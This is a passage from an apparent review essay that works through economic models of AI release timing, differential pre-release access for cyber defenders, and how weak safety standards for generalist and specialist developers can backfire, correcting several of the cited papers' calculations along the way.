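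*Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) has the model closest to an AI release, in which a product improves for as long as a firm holds it back. The leader has the market to itself until the follower releases a better product. If customers differ little in how much they value quality, the result is a preemption race. If they differ a lot, the leader can release at the date that suits it best, and the follower earns more. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium. It can't occur in Qi's example, where the later and better model never wins more than 30 per cent of the market. Whether AI firms race may therefore depend on how easily customers switch to a better model that arrives later.

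### Does a waiting period make models worse?

Suppose firms must wait a time *D* between announcing a model and releasing it, and the model stays frozen in between. A firm that announces at time *a* and leads gets

exp(−*r*(*a* + *D*)) × *q*(*a*) × 0.7.

A firm that follows does best by announcing at 2.40, and gets

exp(−*r*(2.40 + *D*)) × 0.91 × 0.3.

Both payoffs contain the factor exp(−*rD*), which cancels when a firm compares them to decide whether to lead, so *D* doesn't affect the decision. Leading still becomes better than following at 0.38, and quality at the announcement is still 0.32. In the appendix, Qi cancels the factor in the same way and arrives at the original condition, but the conclusion Qi then states, that the announcement comes earlier by the length of the wait, doesn't follow.

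In Qi's own case, for example, with a wait of 0.19, a firm that announced at 0.19 and led would get 0.12, but it could get 0.21 by following, so neither firm would announce then. The leader instead announces at 0.38 and releases at 0.58, and the follower releases at 2.59. Welfare, already tiny, falls by 2 per cent because everything happens slightly later. If the unit of time is a year, a 30-day wait would reduce both firms' payoffs by less than 1 per cent.

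If firms could keep improving the model during the wait, they would announce earlier. For any wait shorter than 0.38, they would announce at 0.38 minus the wait and release at 0.38 with the same quality as before. Qi assumes that firms would still announce on the same date as before, and so treats this as the case in which delays work. In both versions, a short wait leaves quality at release unchanged.

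In Qi's model, nobody learns anything during the waiting period, so waiting cannot help. A real review is meant to find faults that the developer then repairs, or to stop a release altogether, so these results do not show that a real waiting period is useless.

### The minimum standard survives, if it is high enough

A standard of 0.93, which firms reach at 2.64, passes both checks. That is later than the best date for a lone firm, and further waiting only loses money. If both release at 2.64, each gets 0.357. A firm that let its rival go first would get at most 0.214. Releasing together is therefore an equilibrium this time, and welfare is 0.705, as Qi calculated. The second check doesn't affect the result either, because the rule acts on quality and involves no wait. Adding a review period would again multiply every payoff by the same factor, and both firms would still submit their models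 at 2.64.

Qi's claim about weaker standards fails. Under a standard of 0.48, which firms reach at 0.65, half the market is worth 0.224, slightly more than the 0.215 from following, so both firms release as soon as the rule allows. Welfare is −0.06, compared with +0.06 under no rule, because society gets two mediocre models instead of one poor model and one good one. By Qi's welfare formula, any standard that firms reach between about 0.61 and 0.74 does worse than no standard. Lower standards raise welfare because they improve the leader's model without giving the follower a reason to release at the same time. Standards above that range also raise welfare.

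| Rule | Release dates in Qi | Welfare in Qi | Dates recalculated | Welfare recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both 0.38 | −0.587 | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.057 |
| Delay of 0.19 | Both 0.38, at lower quality | −1.144 | 0.58 and 2.59 | 0.056 |
| Safety tax | Both 0.78 | 0.109 | 0.78 and 2.54 | 0.407 |
| Both firms bound to 2.40 | Both 2.40 | 0.702 | Both 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Standard of 0.93 | Both 2.64 | 0.705 | Both 2.64 | 0.705 |

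The tax still closes about 54 per cent of the gap after the correction. Qi states that a taxed firm with no rival would choose the planner's date of 2.64, but the firm would choose 2.54 because it weighs the harm against the value of the whole market, while the planner weighs it against half that value. Doubling the tax would make the two dates match.

After the first check, a firm that commits to waiting no longer lowers its own payoff. Suppose only one firm can bind itself to wait until 2.40. It comes second and gets 0.215, the same as it would have got without the commitment. Its rival no longer has to hurry, so it releases just before 2.40 and gets 0.50, and welfare rises to 0.70. In the two-firm table at the start, a firm that held back alone lost half its payoff. Here it loses nothing because the race had already eliminated the advantage of releasing first. This result is hard to reconcile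 with Qi's use of Anthropic's 2026 policy revision as evidence that restraint by one firm is untenable.

Mutual restraint is harder to arrange. It would give each firm a payoff of 0.358, but if one firm has promised to wait until time 2.40, the other does better by making no promise and releasing just before then. The firms would need a contract or an enforceable conditional commitment.

### When a disaster also hurts the firms

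*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Qi, 2025) models firms that lose nothing when their systems do harm. Competing firms deploy a system once its value reaches *I*/(*π*(1 − 2*S*)), where *I* is the investment, *π* is the probability that the system is safe, and *S* is close to 0 when the winner takes everything. The threshold for society is (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *D* here is the cost of catastrophe. If *I* is 1, *π* is 0.9 and *D* is 10, firms in a winner-takes-all race deploy once the system is worth about 1.1, while society's threshold is about 3.3.

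The stated result is that firms always deploy too early, but the proof covers only values of *S* close to 0. If *S* is 0.4 and the other numbers stay the same, the firms' threshold is 5.6 and they deploy too late. If *D* is truly catastrophic, they again deploy too early.

Fudenberg returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. If it is high, the firms keep pace with safety research without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are equilibria.

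Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms grow by 20 per cent a year while they race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing down to match it would cut their profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both firms are better off slowing down once racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. This threshold is very high, which suggests that self-interest alone would restrain firms only when they believed they were in serious danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society.

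This model is about how fast to develop, and in its main version firms release a system as soon as they build it. But it shows that rivalry does not always speed things up, contrary to the impression preemption games give. *Racing to Ruin* observes of a similar game that once the frontier itself creates a shared risk, the question becomes how far firms push it before they stop.

### Learning whether a model is safe

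In Qi's main model, everyone knows how harmful a release will be. An extension lets firms release in stages. A smaller release brings fewer sales and less harm, but the firm learns less from it about the true risk. Qi argues that firms should start with a narrow release when the risk is uncertain, and that a larger first-mover advantage shortens this stage. Qi only sketches a proof.

In the working paper *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study much more carefully how firms learn whether a system is safe. Their model has two periods. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes a disaster, after which the firm pays a liability *L* and withdraws the system. A firm can release in the first period and find out for certain whether its system is safe, or spend that period on beta testing, which catches an unsafe system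 only some of the time.

Suppose a lone firm has a system with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, *L* is 5, and both periods count equally. Releasing at once is worth 0.6 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 if testing catches every unsafe system, so the firm waits. If testing catches only half of them, waiting is worth 0.3, and the firm releases because release is a better test of safety. This depends on the firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system, so a developer that publishes open weights, which can't be recalled, loses the benefit of finding out early.

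The model now includes a rival. Either both firms' systems are safe or both are unsafe, as might happen if they build on similar methods. Testing always reveals whether a system is safe, and whichever firm releases first keeps 65 per cent of the market. Each cell lists the first firm's payoff first.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.32 |
| Firm releases | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.30 |

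These illustrative numbers are calculated from Choi and colleagues' payoff rules. Each firm waits if it expects the other to wait, and releases if it expects the other to release. Both firms do worse when both release, an outcome Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the two systems' risks were independent, a firm would do slightly better by waiting even if its rival released (0.384 against 0.380), and the equilibrium in which both release would disappear. Similar systems make racing more likely because a firm whose own model turns out safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and the early lead to matter.

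The opposite failure can also occur when testing is poor and the two systems share the same risks. Each firm would then like the other to release first so that it can learn from the result. Both may hold back, even though their joint profits would be higher if both released. This cannot happen in Qi's model, because a firm there learns nothing from a rival's release.

Choi and colleagues find that liability should be below the full harm to society, because a firm doesn't receive the full benefit of a safe system. If a disaster does 10 units of harm to society and consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns, liability should be 5 units. This aligns the firms' joint interests with society's but doesn't stop them from racing each other. To address the race, Choi and colleagues suggest that governments reduce first-mover advantages, or regulate the firms directly if they can't.

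Uncertainty also weakens the case for a safety tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers and regulators may disagree about the risk, and that the regulator can't observe what a developer expects. A tax based on expected harm then doesn't work as intended. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial, between public release and withdrawal. Qi's tax avoids this problem only because everyone in the model knows the harm function.

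The closest peer-reviewed work, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), models a whole economy instead of two rivals. Many sectors can adopt a risky new technology while society gradually learns how much damage it does. The best adoption path is gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. Qi assumes the opposite relationship, that a better model is safer, but damage that grows with productivity seems the more natural assumption for abilities such as finding flaws in software.

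Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes, and that a single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, an earlier version of their paper tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. Under such limits, a developer would face different rules for different customers, and might release a model to software companies well before it could sell the same model to hospitals.

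## Giving defenders the model before attackers

In most of the timing models, a release reaches everyone at once and attackers are represented only as an amount of harm. *The Oracle's Gambit*, a paper by Christoph Landolt, Tobias Lorenz, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz for the October 2026 GameSec conference, makes the attacker a player. A developer, called the lab, has built a model that is good at finding software flaws. The lab chooses the length of the pre-release window, during which only defenders have the model.

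The policy of giving defenders access first predates Landolt and colleagues' game. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls it differential access, meaning that developers shape who can use AI with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Landolt and colleagues model this policy with defined moves and numerical values. Their players are one lab, one defender and one attacker, with no rival lab or regulator.

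### Deadlines for disclosing a flaw

The game comes from the economics of vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's vendor privately and publishes the details after a deadline. Publishing at once would help attackers before a patch exists, but a vendor that expects permanent secrecy has little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who sets the deadline and a vendor who then decides when to patch. In the model, the best deadline is between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy.

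Ninety days became the industry's standard deadline for patching a vulnerability before its details were published. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor produced a patch within 90 days, users had another 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details.

A deadline like this protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. It also helps if attackers need a long time to work out the flaw from a published patch. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI weakens both conditions. They start from a result by Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when attackers need few resources to search for unknown ones. Attackers then strike whether or not flaws are disclosed, so disclosure helps them little. If AI reduces the resources needed to almost nothing, secrecy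 protects nobody for long, and the defender's remaining advantage is a better model than the attacker's.

Disclosure practice is changing for similar reasons. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others from January 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead leaves deadlines open by default because the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones.

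Shorter deadlines are compatible with a long pre-release window because a deadline limits how long a known flaw stays secret, while the window limits who has the tool that finds flaws.

### How the game works

The lab moves first and commits to one of three policies. Public release gives the new model to both sides at once. Pre-release gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after *W* rounds. Under an embargo, both sides have only the previous model for all 48 rounds of the game.

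The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit one or more flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it, after which users install it gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, which it can then use every round. Each player takes one action per round, and its AI model determines the chance that the action succeeds, except that shipping a patch always succeeds. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also try to work backwards from it instead of searching for the flaw.

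An exploit does 1 unit of damage per round while nobody has the patch, and less as more users install it. The attacker gains what the defender loses, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Each player can see the other's progress.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game by backward induction, starting from the end. After the last round, no more damage can occur, so every position is worth 0. In the last round, an attacker with a working exploit for an unpatched flaw does 1 unit of damage.

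Suppose the attacker has found a flaw but has no exploit yet, and the defender hasn't started. The attacker has a 0.26 chance of building an exploit each round. With two rounds left, the expected damage is 0.26, because a success leaves one round in which to use the exploit. With three rounds left, a success leaves two rounds of damage and a failure leads to the two-round case, so the expected damage is 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.71. Repeating the calculation back to the first round, for every position and every pair of moves, gives the value of the whole game. Players may randomise where a predictable move would help their opponent.

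The lab does this for each of its 50 options, the embargo and every window from 0 to 48 rounds. It chooses the one with the highest payoff:

lab's payoff = defender's welfare − *c* × rounds withheld from the attacker

The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage, minus 0.05 for each action the defender takes. The lab loses the delay cost, *c*, for each round it keeps the model from the public. In the main results, *c* is also 0.05, which is a twentieth of the damage that one fully exposed flaw does in a round.

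### Where the numbers come from

Each round represents seven days, and a patch reaches all users nine rounds after it ships. Landolt and colleagues base this delay on an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. The modeled rollout is probably too fast, because if users install a patch at a steady pace over 63 days, the average user has it after about 32 days, roughly half the industry average.

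Nobody has measured the chance that a given AI model helps someone build a patch in a week. To estimate such chances, researchers often use the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with a language model playing different personas. The release game uses five such personas: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five run on GPT-5.1, which isn't one of the models they assess. They estimate the chance of success per round at each stage from benchmark results and the developers' own test reports.

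| Model | Find flaw | Build exploit | Build patch | Test patch | Attacker's average rounds | Defender's average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

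The last two columns are calculated from the success rates. An action that succeeds with probability 0.31 takes an average of 1/0.31 rounds, or about 3.2. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 rounds to have a working exploit, or about 7.1. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 rounds, plus one to ship the patch, or about 10.2. These averages are for one flaw and don't account for the attacker working backward from a published patch.

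### Why the gap matters more than the shared level

Suppose the lab has Mythos Preview ready and both players currently use Opus 4.6. The next table compares the three policies, assuming both players take exactly their average time and, under pre-release, the attacker finishes before the window closes.

| Policy | Attacker's exploit ready | Defender's patch ships | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Round 11.7 | Round 13.2 | 6.0 |
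| Public release | Round 7.1 | Round 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Pre-release | Round 11.7 | Round 10.2 | 3.1 |

Public release speeds up both players, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 rounds to 3.1. The attacker does full damage during those 3.1 rounds, then the equivalent of another 4.5 rounds of full damage while users install the patch, which better AI does not speed up in this game. Under pre-release, the defender is as fast as under public release, but the attacker is as slow as before. The patch ships 1.5 rounds before the exploit is ready, and about a sixth of users install it in that time.

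The full game, which includes chance and the second route to an exploit, gives similar results. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the defender's welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Attack frequency, apparently the share of rounds in which the attacker uses an exploit, rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

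They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of stages, but their own rates don't fully support this. With GPT-4o or o4-mini on both sides, the defender is faster on average despite the extra stages, and the attacker leads only from Opus 4.5 onwards. If every rate had risen between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the same proportion as the rate for finding flaws, the attacker's lead would have shrunk from 1.5 rounds to 1.3. It grew because the GPT-5.1 panel rated Mythos Preview 86 per cent better at building exploits but less than 30 per cent better at building and testing patches. A future model that was mainly better at testing patches would favour the defender even if everyone had it.

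The game's short length also makes the shared upgrade look worse. With GPT-4o, the average attacker needs 39 rounds to prepare an exploit and the game ends at round 48, so most of the damage the attacker could do isn't counted. In a longer game, a better shared model would probably help the defender overall, although a head start would still help more.

### How long the window should be

Landolt and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty about the rates would change which policy is best. For each step from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of rates based on the average and spread of the panel's estimates, and solved the one-flaw game for each set. Pre-release was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws.

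| New model | Draws in which pre-release was best | Median window, in rounds | Middle 80% of windows | Defender's average rounds to ship | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87% | 25 | 8 to 36 | 21.0 | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 | 9 to 25 | 15.0 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 | 2 to 15 | 13.2 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 | 9 to 15 | 10.2 | 23% |

The windows are roughly as long as the defender needs to find a flaw and ship a patch. In the paper's main result, for Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best window doubles from 12 rounds to 24, or about 168 days, because a defender that can take only one action per round needs about 20 rounds to patch both. Compared with public release, the window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and cuts attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

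The 168-day figure therefore depends heavily on the number of flaws. The game allows at most three, because the number of positions to solve grows exponentially with the number of flaws. Real defenders face many more flaws but also work on them in parallel, so the right window could be longer or shorter. Landolt and colleagues treat the game as a guide to the best policy, not to the exact length of the window.

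### The cost of waiting

Apart from the small cost of the defender's own actions, pre-release can't harm the defender in this game, whatever the panel's estimates are. A player with better tools could always imitate one with worse tools by skipping some rounds, so keeping the new model from the attacker never increases the damage. An embargo is almost never the best choice, because a pre-release that lasts all 48 rounds delays the lab just as long and gives the defender a better model. The 80 to 95 per cent therefore measures how often the benefit of a head start exceeds the cost of delay.

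Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values in an artificial example. In one band of values, the best window was longer than zero but shorter than the whole game. They chose 0.05 from that band, which means an intermediate window is partly a result of how they set up the calculation.

They acknowledge that the window's length depends on this choice, but they found pre-release best for Mythos Preview at every delay cost they examined, with either one flaw or two. The 24-round window gains 3.48, against a total delay cost of 1.2, or 0.05 per round. It would still match public release at a delay cost of 0.145 per round, nearly three times as high. Above that, a shorter window might still be worthwhile.

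The lab's payoff also counts damage to defenders as if it were the lab's own loss. Halving the weight on that damage would have the same effect on the lab's choice as doubling the delay cost. At a delay cost of 0.05, a lab that gave the damage about a third of its full weight would be indifferent between the 24-round window and public release. A lab that gave it no weight, like the firms in Qi's timing game, would release at once.

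Waiting may cost some labs less than this suggests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for labs to control their most cyber-capable models while still making money from them. A lab that charges defenders during the window loses only the sales it would have made to everyone else.

Landolt and colleagues warn that a lab may choose a shorter window than would be best for society, and they leave ways to correct its incentives to later work. With their numbers, the shortfall is small, since the lab's 24-round window gains 3.48 and keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 for the whole game would gain 3.75. The problem becomes serious only if the lab cares much less about defenders than they assume.

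They also defend the zero-sum assumption as cautious, because an attacker who wants only to do damage is the worst case. The assumption is cautious for estimating harm, but it can overstate the case for waiting. If real attackers did half as much damage, the benefit of the window would halve, while the losses from delay would stay the same.

### Rates estimated by a language model

In Lorenz and Fritz's tests of the elicitation method, panels predicted an AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark from other agents' results. Predictions by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, which is good evidence that a panel can use benchmark data sensibly. But the release game requires an estimate of the chance of completing one stage of real security work in a week, and there is no true value to compare that estimate with.

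The bigger problem is that the spread between personas is a poor guide to uncertainty. On one set of ransomware questions, the estimates of different personas running on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points after they had read each other's reasons, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on GPT-5.1 are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. In the benchmark tests, the ranges that personas considered plausible contained the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread or the disagreement between different models.

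The 150 draws use the spread among the GPT-5.1 personas, so they probably cover too narrow a range. They also vary each rate separately, so they can't show what happens if the panel was too optimistic about every defensive rate at once. This matters because the rates for building and testing patches affect the damage more than any others. However, varying the rates separately can make the new model worse than the old one by chance, which counts against pre-release. That may be why support was lowest for Opus 4.6, whose estimated rates are close to those of Opus 4.5.

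Landolt and colleagues reply that the estimates determine the size of the protective gap but not whether it protects. That is correct in their game, where a head start can't hurt. But the estimates matter for the release decision, because a small gap may not be worth the delay.

### Leaks and rival labs

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker never gets the new model early. Suppose instead that it leaks at the start with probability *p*, both players know whether it has leaked, and the lab still makes the public wait 24 rounds. The expected benefit is 3.48 × (1 − *p*), and the loss from delay is still 1.2. Pre-release does better than public release as long as *p* is below about 65 per cent. If the loss from each round of delay were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the limit would be 31 per cent.

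If a rival lab publicly releases an equally capable model, the effect is the same as a leak, because the attacker can use the rival's model instead. This danger seems real, since one of Anthropic's reasons for shortening its disclosure deadlines was that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If that is true across companies, one lab can't guarantee defenders a 168-day head start, whatever it commits to.

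Rivals would also change how much a lab loses by waiting. Here the lab loses the same amount with each round of waiting. But if the first lab to release wins extra customers, as in Qi's game, a lab that expected a rival to launch next month might see little reason to extend defenders' early access past that date. Landolt and colleagues list competition between labs among future extensions.

### Defenders who can't keep up

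The game has a single defender who gets the new model, patches the flaw and ships the patch to everyone. In practice, whoever finds a flaw often has to persuade someone else to fix it. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629. Many reports may have been recent, so these numbers don't give a patching rate, but they suggest that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. Mozilla, by contrast, maintains Firefox itself, and it used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the browser before the public release.

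Access is also uneven. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Quartz (2026). IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that such programmes protect many outsiders, because the partners' software is widely used, but that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved. An article in Lawfare criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for having no concrete plan to help the organisations most in need turn access into better defences. A hospital without the staff to act on the model's findings could fail to patch anything before attackers get the model.

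Shorter disclosure deadlines add to the pressure on defenders. After finding a flaw, the modelled defender using Mythos Preview takes about seven weeks on average to build, test and ship a patch, and finishes within four weeks only about a quarter of the time. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, fears that Project Zero's new policy will eventually make software maintainers burn out and give up.

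The game has no regulator, so nobody can require a window or extend one that the lab has made too short. Even a compulsory window might not achieve much if it were brief. The longest wait under the voluntary American scheme of June 2026 is thirty days, or about four rounds. A defender with Mythos Preview would have less than a 4 per cent chance of finding a flaw and shipping a patch in that time, because it would have to succeed at every stage on the first attempt. The attacker would still have to wait a month for the new model, but the defender would do most of its work after the window had closed.

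## A regulator that sets a safety standard or an openness threshold

A regulator setting a safety standard must decide how strict to make it and which companies must meet it. A hospital chatbot, for example, may run on a general-purpose model that one company built and another adapted. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the first company as a "generalist" and the second as a "specialist". In this model, a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Stricter standards for both companies can make it safer and also increase their profits.

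The regulator here is a fixed rule with no payoff of its own, and the generalist has no rival.

### The order of moves

The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, for the final product, or for both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist invests in safety and performance, or stays out.
4. The specialist invests further, or stays out.
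5. The product earns revenue, and the companies split it as agreed.

If either company stays out, both get 0. The generalist therefore decides whether to hand over its model and, if so, how safe to make it first. A company that takes part always meets its standard, so the game does not model a regulator that fails to enforce its rule.

Laufer and colleagues prove their main results in a simpler version with safety alone. Let *g* be the safety of the generalist's model, *s* the safety of the final product, and *d* the generalist's share of the revenue. In their worked example, the payoffs are

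generalist's payoff = *d* × *s* − *g*²

specialist's payoff = (1 − *d*) × *s* − (*s* − *g*)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more of it a company does. Revenue equals *s*, so customers pay more for a safer product.

### How a weak standard lowers safety

Without a standard, the companies agree to split revenue equally. Each then invests in safety until the cost of a little more equals its half of the revenue that would bring in. The generalist raises safety to 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

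Now suppose the regulator requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and sets no requirement for the generalist. The companies were already reaching 0.50, but the rule gives the generalist a reason to stop working on safety. Before the rule, the specialist would have added only 0.25 to an unsafe model. Now it has to add the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The work costs it 0.240 and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it goes ahead for a profit of 0.005. The generalist does no safety work and earns 0.245, up from 0.1875, while final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

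The fall is small because 0.49 is close to the original level. With the same equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 also backfires, and a standard of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. The harmful range is wider when the generalist keeps more of the revenue, starting at 0.45 if it keeps a fifth and at about 0.30 if it keeps four fifths. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard backfires whenever both companies get a share.

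The split may not stay equal, because the companies bargain after they learn the standard. In the paper's proof, they choose the split that gives them the highest total payoff. The generalist's share then rises to 88 per cent, which gives it a payoff of 0.37 and the specialist nothing. Economists more often use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two payoffs. Under that rule, the generalist's share falls to about a quarter, and each company gets 0.125, a third less than with no standard. Final safety is 0.49 under either rule. Under Nash bargaining, the weak standard therefore hurts both companies as well as their customers. Both companies would prefer the generalist to keep investing, but it can't bind itself to do so.

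### Stricter standards for both companies

If the regulator instead requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the final product, each company does half the work and earns 0.25. Safety doubles, and both companies earn a third more than they did without regulation.

A single company that owned both businesses would choose these same levels. Two separate companies do less because half the revenue from each one's work goes to the other. They could agree to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had promised. The standards prevent that. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and describe regulation as a commitment device.

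The next table compares the rules when the companies always split the revenue equally. The results for a standard of 1 on the final product alone and for a standard on the generalist alone follow from the same payoffs but are not in the paper.

| Standard | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
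| 0.49 for the final product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the final product | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Only the last rule leaves both companies better off. A strict standard that applies only to the final product achieves the same safety, but the generalist does just enough work to keep the specialist in the market and takes all the profit. A standard that applies only to the generalist makes the product safer but leaves the generalist worse off.

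Laufer and colleagues suggest that the value of commitment may help explain why AI companies sometimes call for regulation. A developer that wants rules for the uses of AI but not for its own models may have a less flattering reason, since the table shows that the generalist earns the most when a strict standard applies only to its customers.

A token standard for the generalist isn't enough to prevent backfiring. If the final product must reach 0.49 and the generalist's model must reach 0.1, the generalist does the minimum and still earns more than it would without regulation. It invests as much as it originally did only when its own standard is about 0.24 or higher. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues confirm that backfiring can occur when both companies face standards, but not when only the generalist does.

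A regulator can keep a standard from backfiring by setting the final standard at or above the level the market already reaches. This is harder when one standard covers several industries. In an example with one generalist and three specialists, a standard of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three markets. Weak minimum standards could also do harm in Qi's timing game, but there the harm came from both firms releasing as soon as the rule allowed.

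### Performance, and customers who pay for safety

In the full game, the companies also invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 examples with different standards and revenue splits. They found both harmful and mutually beneficial standards under each of three bargaining rules.

The results also depend on how safety work affects the cost of improving performance. If safety work lowers that cost, the generalist may voluntarily exceed its standard. If safety work raises it sharply, the companies divide the work. When only one of them faces a standard, that company works on safety and the other on performance.

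The most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, companies would do no safety work without a rule, so no standard could make the product less safe. Regulation also couldn't raise profits, because safety would only be a cost. Customers may well pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help an attacker break into someone else's network. The payoffs leave out harm to third parties, so the game is of little use for judging standards meant to prevent it.

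In the game, the specialist also cannot make the model it receives less safe, only safer. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially when its weights are open. A standard that applies only to the generalist might therefore achieve much less in practice than it does in the game.

A rival generalist would probably reduce the risk that regulation backfires. A specialist that makes almost no profit from an unsafe model has a strong incentive to switch to a supplier that has done more of the safety work.

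### A threshold for openness

Some rules depend on how open a model is. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, unless the developer charges for the models. Under Singapore's framework for generative AI, an open-source model should come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it. A developer that publishes only the weights might therefore qualify as open in one place but not in another.

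In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study how a developer responds to such a definition. They place openness on a scale from 0, where the developer doesn't release the model, to 1, where it publishes every component with no limits on use. The law sets a threshold on this scale and penalizes a developer that releases a model below it. Here too, the regulator is a fixed rule, and there is one developer, one specialist and no rival.

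The developer already has a model with performance *a*. After the regulator announces the threshold and the penalty, the developer and the specialist bargain over *d*, the developer's share of the revenue from the closed part of the model. The developer then chooses *w*, and the specialist improves the model to performance *b*. Their payoffs are

developer's payoff = (*kw* + *d*(1 − *w*)) × *b* − *aw* − *c*(1 − *w*)*b* − any penalty

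specialist's payoff = (1 − *d*(1 − *w*)) × *b* − (*b* − *a*)²/*w* − *cwb*

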